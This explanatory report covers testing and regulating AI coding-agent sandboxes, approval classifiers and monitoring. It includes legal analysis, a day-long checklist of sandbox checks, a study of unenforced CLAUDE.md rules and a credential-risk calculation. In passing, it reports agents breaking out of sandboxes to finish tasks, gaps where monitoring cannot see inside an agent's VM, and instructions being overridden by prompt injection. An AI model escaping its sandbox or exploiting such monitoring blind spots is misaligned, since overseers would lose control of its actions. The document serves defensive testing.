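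Expiry dates are simple, but they have little to do with whether the software has changed. It would make more sense for a certificate to list the files that enforce the limit and the tools that run outside it, and to lapse when either list changes. The developer would then have a reason to keep that part of the product small and stable. An expiry date would still be useful as a backstop, because attackers' methods improve even when the software stays the same.

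### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

The certificates above are mostly voluntary. As of December 2026, neither the EU nor any US state appears to require an outside test of a coding agent's sandbox. The EU's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) comes closest. It covers "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software sold in the EU, along with the remote processing they need to work. Coding agents that users install very likely qualify, and an approval classifier on the developer's servers may count as part of the product. Services that run entirely in the cloud mostly fall outside the Act.

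The main duties apply from 11 December 2027, according to Cyber Exchange's *From Across the Channel*. Manufacturers will then have to show that their products meet the Act's security requirements. The unofficial guide cyberresilienceact.eu explains who may do this by self-assessment:

- Ordinary products: the manufacturer can assess its own product.
- Important products, Class I: the manufacturer can do so if it follows recognised European standards or specifications, or holds a European cybersecurity certificate.
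- Important products, Class II, and critical products: self-assessment isn't enough. itcko's *Cyber Resilience Act* lists third-party assessment for Class II, and either that or an EU certification scheme for critical products.

Class II includes hypervisors, container runtimes and firewalls, which are components of many agent sandboxes. But the Act classifies a product by its core function, and containing a Class II component doesn't put a product in Class II. A hypervisor sold separately would therefore need an outside assessment, while the developer of a coding agent that contains the same hypervisor could probably do its own assessment. The outside review would then miss the code around such components, where most of the faults in agent sandboxes were. Open source products in the important classes can also avoid third-party assessment if their developers publish the technical documentation.

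Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report faults that attackers are actively exploiting and severe incidents that affect a product's security, according to *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. A manufacturer must send a warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report on a fault is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available, and the final report on an incident is due a month after the 72-hour notification. The duty also covers products that were on sale before it began.

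The reports go to ENISA and national response teams, not the public, although the Act separately requires manufacturers to inform affected users. *CRA Reporting* (Brombach, 2026) quotes the Act's test for active exploitation as "reliable evidence that it has been abused by a malicious actor". On the public evidence, neither network fault in Anthropic's sandbox-runtime would have met this test, since nobody has reported a theft through them. It is unclear whether an agent that breaks out of its sandbox to finish a task counts as a "malicious actor". The manufacturer might have to report such a case as a severe incident instead.

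The duties that begin in December 2027 would help users more. After releasing a security update, a manufacturer will have to publish a description of the fault, the affected versions, the severity and what users should do. In justified cases, it may delay publication until users have had a chance to install the update. A silent repair like those in sandbox-runtime would then be hard to defend in the EU, even if nobody had exploited the fault.

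### The AI Act's evaluation powers

*Article 92* of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission's AI Office evaluate general-purpose AI models, the kind on which agents run. The Office can do this if the information a developer provides isn't enough to judge whether the developer has obeyed the Act, or to investigate risks serious enough to affect the whole EU.

The detailed rules took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission demand access to a model's source code, its weights (the numbers that training produces) and the infrastructure that hosts it. The Commission can demand the same level of access that the developer's own employees have, and can make the developer turn off logging of the evaluators' activity.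 This is much more access than OpenAI granted Transluce or Apollo Research.

The Commission can appoint outside experts. When judging their independence, it has to consider any contracts they had with the developer during at least the previous 12 months. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

All of these powers concern models, and a sandbox on a programmer's laptop is not part of the infrastructure that hosts the model. The Commission could still take an interest in the sandbox if the developer cited it as a way of reducing the model's risks.

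### US state laws

As of July 2026, Illinois had the only US AI law that required outside audits of developers (DLA Piper, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026, and the yearly audits start on 1 January 2028 (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in its text before final passage, applies to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. An auditor checks whether the developer has followed its framework and the law's other requirements. The developer must publish the audit report within 30 days,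 but may remove trade secrets and security details.

A leak of one company's passwords from a sandbox is far below that threshold, so an auditor could do everything the law requires without testing the sandbox. The framework must also cover models that get around oversight inside the developer's company, which might bring internal sandboxes into the audit. The bill's definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody and began in a security test, so it might not have qualified.

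California passed two laws in September that regulate AI auditors but don't oblige developers to hire one, although Fox-Sowell (2026), in *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, calls them "new audit requirements". Under the first, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), nobody has to undergo an audit to develop or operate an AI system, and a state agency must set criteria by January 2028 for recognising expert auditors. In a lawsuit over harm, a court can consider an audit done to these standards, but the audit doesn't settle the case. The second law, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), creates a register of AI auditors and from January 2029 bars unregistered ones from auditing compliance with state law. Both laws cover AI "systems" as well as models, so California's auditors could examine an agent's safety tools if a developer asked.

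By contrast, the final version of New York's frontier AI law drops the original's requirement for yearly audits, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Large developers only have to disclose how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing catastrophic risks. In May 2026 a state senator introduced a bill on third-party verification, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

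### Where agent tools fall

Laws about models apply to whoever trained the model. New York's law doesn't cover a company that only builds applications on other developers' models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). If two companies sold identical sandboxes, only the one that also trains large models would have duties under the law, and none of those duties would require it to test the sandbox.

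The EU's AI Act partly closes this gap by letting the AI Office supervise an AI system whose developer also made the underlying model, as with Claude Code and Codex. But the office can only enforce existing duties, and few apply to ordinary coding agents. The Act's strictest rules for AI systems are for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring.

The Cyber Resilience Act applies to the tools themselves. It suits sandboxes and permission systems well, because a security flaw in one is a familiar kind of software fault. It suits approval classifiers less well, because a classifier that misses 17% of dangerous actions may be working exactly as its developer expects. The law doesn't make clear whether each miss counts as a vulnerability or only an unusually high miss rate does. Developers could reduce this uncertainty by publishing the miss rate above which they would consider a classifier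 faulty.

### Official guidance

NIST, the US standards institute, published a framework for managing AI risks in 2023. The framework is voluntary, as the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* notes. It deals mainly with how organisations should identify and handle risks, so a tester can't use it to pass or fail a sandbox.

NIST's older catalogue of security controls for computer systems, Special Publication 800-53, is more useful here. One control, SC-7(5), requires a system to deny network traffic by default and allow it only by exception. A tester can check this by attempting a connection with an empty allowlist. Claude Code's sandbox would have failed this test in October 2025. The test would not have revealed the Cowork fault, because Anthropic's address was a permitted exception.

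The UK's AISI has mostly contributed tests rather than requirements. SandboxEscapeBench shows which known weaknesses a model can exploit, but it sets no pass mark for products. A buyer could write the benchmark's list of weaknesses into a contract and require the developer to show that the delivered version has none of them.

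## What users can check before relying on a tool

Few users can negotiate such a contract, but anyone who can install an agent can test whether its sandbox enforces the basic limits. Two people with a spare computer for each operating system can do this in about a day. Their tests are cruder than laboratory measurements, but they cover the version and settings that the team will use.

### A day of checks

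The team first records the details needed to make a claim checkable, such as the version, operating system, permission mode and sandbox settings. It then creates a marker file, a text file containing a random phrase, in the home folder but outside the project. It also picks two web addresses, one to put on the allowlist and one to leave off. In Claude Code, it turns off retries outside the sandbox and removes any exemptions and saved rules for the web tool, since these would make the results unclear.

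The table shows what to expect from Claude Code with its sandbox on, based on Anthropic's documentation.

| Check | Expected result | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The agent runs a command that creates a file in the home folder | The command fails | Whether commands can read files there |
| A command reads the marker file | It succeeds by default, and fails once the user blocks reads of the home folder | Whether other tools can read the file |
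| A command contacts the unlisted address | Claude Code asks the user or the classifier, or refuses if the strict allowlist is on | Whether data can leave through a listed address |
| With the strict allowlist on and empty, a command tries both addresses | Both attempts fail | Whether another route exists, such as a local service |
| The file tools, web tool, hooks and each add-on try the same file and addresses | The sandbox stops none of them, though permission rules may stop the built-in tools | What an add-on might do after an update |
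| Someone removes a required component and restarts the program | Commands run without a sandbox, or the program exits if the user has made the sandbox compulsory | What happens if the sandbox fails during a session |
| The team repeats everything on each operating system | The same results on macOS and Linux, but no sandbox on native Windows | How the next version will behave |

The team should write down the expected results before starting, because some correct results look like failures. It should also run each command in an ordinary terminal to confirm that it succeeds outside the sandbox. Otherwise the team could mistake a broken test server for a working sandbox.

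The agent has to run the test commands itself, because commands that a user types at Claude Code's own prompt usually run outside the sandbox. `ping` and plain `ssh` don't use the sandbox's proxy, so they can't connect from inside it even to an approved address. A failed `ping` therefore doesn't show that the allowlist works. `curl` does use the proxy, which returns a "403" error when it blocks an address.

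Codex has a command, `codex sandbox`, that runs any program under the agent's limits without involving the model. *Codex CLI Security Testing Tools* (Vaughan, 2026) explains that before version 0.125, testers had to ask the agent to try something and watch what happened, which was slow and gave inconsistent results. The command makes the sandbox easy to test, but it doesn't show whether the harness runs the agent's own commands inside the sandbox, so a team needs to test that too.

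Users can test a sandbox by checking which account its commands run under and by trying to write outside the project folder. In *Help test experimental Windows sandbox*, a discussion on Codex's GitHub page, a Windows user reported that these checks showed commands bypassing the sandbox. The user had turned on an optional feature that allowed this in that version. After the user turned it off, the commands ran under the sandbox's restricted account and the writes failed. This is one person's report, but it's a good reason to repeat the checks on every operating system. OpenAI explains that its Windows sandbox works differently because Windows, unlike macOS and Linux, doesn't come with suitable isolation tools.

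The empty allowlist needs its own check because the 2025 fault in Claude Code's sandbox appeared only when the list was empty. The fourth check would have exposed the fault within a minute, even though the third would have passed.

Products also differ in what they do when the sandbox can't start. On Linux, OpenAI's Codex falls back to a built-in helper if bubblewrap is missing, so removing bubblewrap may not be enough to simulate a failure. In Cowork's local version, shell commands stop but the file and web tools keep working, according to an earlier Anthropic help page.

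The team should save the commands as a script and rerun it after every update, change of settings or new add-on, because an update can loosen or tighten limits. Before version 2.1.260, Claude Code's strict sandbox mode also covered commands the user typed, but now it mostly doesn't. Before version 2.1.284, the proxy would connect to an approved domain name even if it led to a service on the user's own computer, but now it refuses by default. A company can update one computer and run the script there before updating the rest.

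A day of testing isn't enough to measure an approval classifier's false negative rate precisely. If a team tries 20 different dangerous actions on dummy targets and the classifier blocks them all, the rate for similar actions could still be as high as 14%. The test is still useful for finding a kind of dangerous action that the classifier regularly allows.

### Instructions and enforced rules

Many users write safety rules in CLAUDE.md, a file of plain-language instructions that Claude Code gives to the model. If the file includes "never run npm publish", the model will probably comply, but nothing forces it to. A deny rule for the same command makes Claude Code block it even if the model tries to run it.

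Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, measured how many of the rules written in CLAUDE.md files Claude Code could enforce. Yan collected 481 public files and extracted 4,661 passages containing words such as "never" or "must". A model judged 870 of these passages to be security rules and matched 144 of those rules (16.6%) to a built-in control.

Two security practitioners then labelled a sample of 180 passages without seeing the model's answers. Under the strict standard, a control had to cover the whole rule, including its conditions, without extra code. 4.4% of the security rules had a control that met this standard (95% confidence interval 2.6% to 6.7%). Under a looser standard, which one practitioner used, the share was 14.3%. Yan therefore puts the share at about 4% to 16%, depending mostly on how closely a control has to match the rule.

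The wording of a rule doesn't reliably show whether a built-in control can enforce it. A deny rule can enforce "do not run rails credentials", but no built-in control can enforce "never commit secrets or tokens", because the controls match commands and file paths and don't inspect the contents of a commit. A deny rule also can't enforce a rule to publish a package only when making a release, because it would block publishing every time.

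The 4.4% isn't the share of rules that projects enforce, because Yan didn't check whether projects had turned the controls on or used something else, such as a program that scans for secrets. The search also found only about two-thirds of the security rules in the files, and most of the rules came from new projects. A matching control may also be weak. Yan counts deny rules for shell commands as matches, but Anthropic warns that such a deny rule is not a security boundary.

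Instructions are still worth writing, since one clear sentence about scope kept the agents in Yang and colleagues' tests within their limits. But those tests didn't include attempts to make the agents ignore that sentence, such as prompt injections.

A user can test whether a control enforces a rule in CLAUDE.md by temporarily deleting the sentence that states the rule and asking for a harmless version of the forbidden action. If the harness still blocks the action, a control enforces the rule. If the action goes ahead, the sentence was the only protection.

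### Reducing what an agent can reach

Even a thorough check leaves some uncertainty, so users should also limit the damage a failure could do. One way is to run the whole agent in a virtual machine or container that someone other than the agent's developer supplies. The file tools, hooks and local add-ons are then inside the boundary too. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* warns that Claude Code's built-in sandbox isn't enough on its own for fully unattended work.

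*SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) describes one such design, a small virtual machine for running Claude Code on a Mac. The agent can access the current project folder, but no other files on the Mac unless the user approves a transfer. A proxy on the Mac adds Claude's login details to outgoing requests, so the details don't have to be kept inside the virtual machine. The user can also block all internet access except to Anthropic's address.

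Prasakis measured the cost in missing functions and didn't measure any loss of speed. SideKernel passed 19 of 23 tests of everyday functions such as sharing files and saving installed software. Docker Sandboxes, a closed-source product, also passed 19, and three other virtual machines passed 12 each. SideKernel's four failures were:

- It can't approve chosen addresses while blocking the rest.
- It doesn't list the sites that the agent contacts.
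- It can't store passwords other than Claude's.
- It doesn't alert programs inside it when a file changes on the Mac.

SideKernel also runs Linux, so it can't test Mac applications. Prasakis built it, chose the tests and ran them, and it has had no formal security review.

SideKernel still lets the agent damage the project folder. It also leaves open the address that Cowork could previously use to upload files to a stranger's account. Users who rely on the internet switch should check that the proxy rejects requests carrying someone else's key, as Cowork's proxy now does.

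Many users skip even these precautions. Prasakis surveyed 68 users of coding agents, a third of whom worked in security, and only 26 (38.2%) were using a sandbox. Of the 35 who had never used one, 21 had never considered it. The survey was small and informal, and sandbox use among ordinary programmers is probably lower.

Limiting the agent's credentials (passwords, keys and other proofs of identity) is often easier than adding a virtual machine. The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, recommends short-lived credentials that work only for the current task. A thief could do much less with a key that expires after an hour and opens one repository than with a programmer's permanent key to everything. The cheat sheet also advises keeping production credentials, which give access to live systems, out of the agent's reach.

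Separate accounts help in the same way. An agent with its own accounts on the computer, the code-sharing site and the cloud service has only the permissions someone gave it. If something goes wrong, the owner can tell the agent's actions from the programmer's and close the agent's accounts without locking out the programmer.

Claude Code can also hide credentials from sandboxed commands by showing them a placeholder. The proxy replaces the placeholder with the real value when a request goes to an approved address. To check this, the user can ask Claude to print the file that contains the credential. On Linux, the placeholder should appear, and on a Mac, the read should fail. If the user describes the secret's format incorrectly, a command may be able to read the real value, because by default Claude Code doesn't hide a file when it finds no match in it.

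Finally, users need logs that the agent can't alter. A cloud service's access records show which key someone used and when, even if the agent's computer is no longer trustworthy. A company can also route Claude Code's approved traffic through a proxy it runs and record the destinations. These logs help the owner decide which passwords to replace after a theft, but they don't prevent one.

### When isolation blinds a company's monitoring

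Anthropic explains that endpoint detection software, such as CrowdStrike's Falcon, can't monitor activity inside Cowork's local virtual machine. The software runs on the host, where the virtual machine appears as a single opaque process. Moving Cowork to the cloud doesn't help, because Anthropic confirms that those sessions run entirely outside the customer's computers.

Anthropic offers two partial replacements. The first exports a record of events to the customer's own log system through OpenTelemetry, a common standard for such data. Niemi describes how the security team at Elastic, a software company, collects events from Claude Code and Cowork this way. For Cowork, an administrator has to set up the export, and current versions send only metadata by default, according to Anthropic. A customer that wants to see shell commands has to change a setting on each device. The export normally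 runs on the employee's computer, so an intruder who controls that computer might be able to stop it.

The second replacement is a set of session transcripts on Anthropic's servers. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* describes it as a beta feature for Enterprise customers. The feature excludes Claude Code on the web and sessions that run through other companies' cloud services. The customer also has to trust Anthropic for these records, whereas exported events at least go to the customer's own system.

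Both replacements record what the agent did through its tools, so they capture less than endpoint detection software would. If a command starts a script that opens a hundred files, the record may contain only the command. An intruder who took over the virtual machine directly, as Armadin did, would probably leave no trace in either.

The exported events improve on ordinary monitoring by recording whether Cowork's approval classifier allowed an action, blocked it or gave no usable answer. These records can reveal a malfunction like the one in Yang and colleagues' test of Opus 5.5. The distinction isn't perfect, because some failed checks also count as blocks.

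A company can use the marker file to test its monitoring. After the day of checks, someone who didn't run them searches the logs for the file's name and the unlisted address. If that person finds nothing, the company would probably miss a real theft too. It could then record more detail, install monitoring inside a virtual machine it controls, or keep the agent away from sensitive work.

### A worked decision

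Suppose a company is deciding whether to spend money on separate accounts and short-lived credentials for an agent. Let *h* be the chance that the agent attempts a seriously harmful action during a year, *f* the chance that the safety tool fails to stop it, and *L* the cost of the damage the agent could then do. The formula is:

> expected yearly loss = *h* × *f* × *L*

The company guesses that *h* is 10%. The agent could do $200,000 of damage with a programmer's full credentials and $5,000 with limited credentials. The company doesn't know *f*, so it tries several values. These figures are invented for illustration.

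| Chance that the tool fails | Expected loss with full credentials | Expected loss with limited credentials |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $200 | $5 |
| 10% | $2,000 | $50 |
| 50% | $10,000 | $250 |
| 100% | $20,000 | $500 |

Limiting the credentials cuts the expected loss to a fortieth in every row, so the company gets this benefit without knowing *f*. Even if the tool never works, the expected loss is only $500. With full credentials, the tool would have to fail no more than 2.5% of the time to match that, and the company can't confirm a rate that low in a day.

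The company needs a rough idea of *f* to decide whether the change is worth its cost. Limited credentials save 10% × *f* × $195,000, or $19,500 × *f*. If they cost $1,000 a year in extra work, they pay for themselves when *f* is above about 5%. The published miss rates for Claude Code's auto mode on dangerous actions run from about 6% to 81%, so the company should make the change if auto mode is its only protection. Nobody has a comparable figure for sandboxes.

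Withholding credentials from the agent reduces *L* more reliably than adding an outer virtual machine. The virtual machine helps only while it remains secure, but an agent can't leak a credential it never had, even if every sandbox fails.

The formula treats *h* and *f* as fixed and independent, but they may not be. An attacker who knows about a hole in the sandbox will attack while it is open. People may also leave an agent unattended more often once they feel safer. If that raised *h* from 10% to 100%, the expected loss with limited credentials and an *f* of 50% would rise from $250 to $2,500. The change would still be worthwhile, but the benefit would be much smaller than planned.

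The average can also be low when the worst loss would bankrupt the company. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $20 million has an expected cost of $20,000, but a small firm couldn't survive the loss. Such a firm should limit *L* even if doing so costs more than it saves on average.

### What individuals, companies and auditors can do

Without much specialist knowledge, users can run the checks, turn on the strict settings and keep valuable credentials away from the agent. If time is short, they should start with the credentials, because keeping those away from the agent protects them even if the sandbox fails.

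A company can also make settings compulsory, but it has to check that employees can't undo them. According to Anthropic, the built-in sandbox is the only form of isolation that Claude Code can enforce across an organisation. A company that provides a standard container instead needs other software to stop people from running Claude Code outside it. Some sandbox settings are lists, and Claude Code adds an employee's entries to the company's unless an administrator locks the list. The company should repeat the checks from an ordinary employee's account and try to loosen each limit. Compulsory settings also don't stop employees from running their own commands outside the sandbox.

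A specialist auditor is better able to search for routes out of the sandbox that the team didn't think to try, and to measure a classifier on hundreds of different cases. If the developer agrees, the auditor can also read closed code and question the staff who handle alerts. A company that hires an auditor should hand over its test script and results at the start, so that it doesn't pay the auditor to find basic faults its own tests can catch, such as a disabled sandbox.
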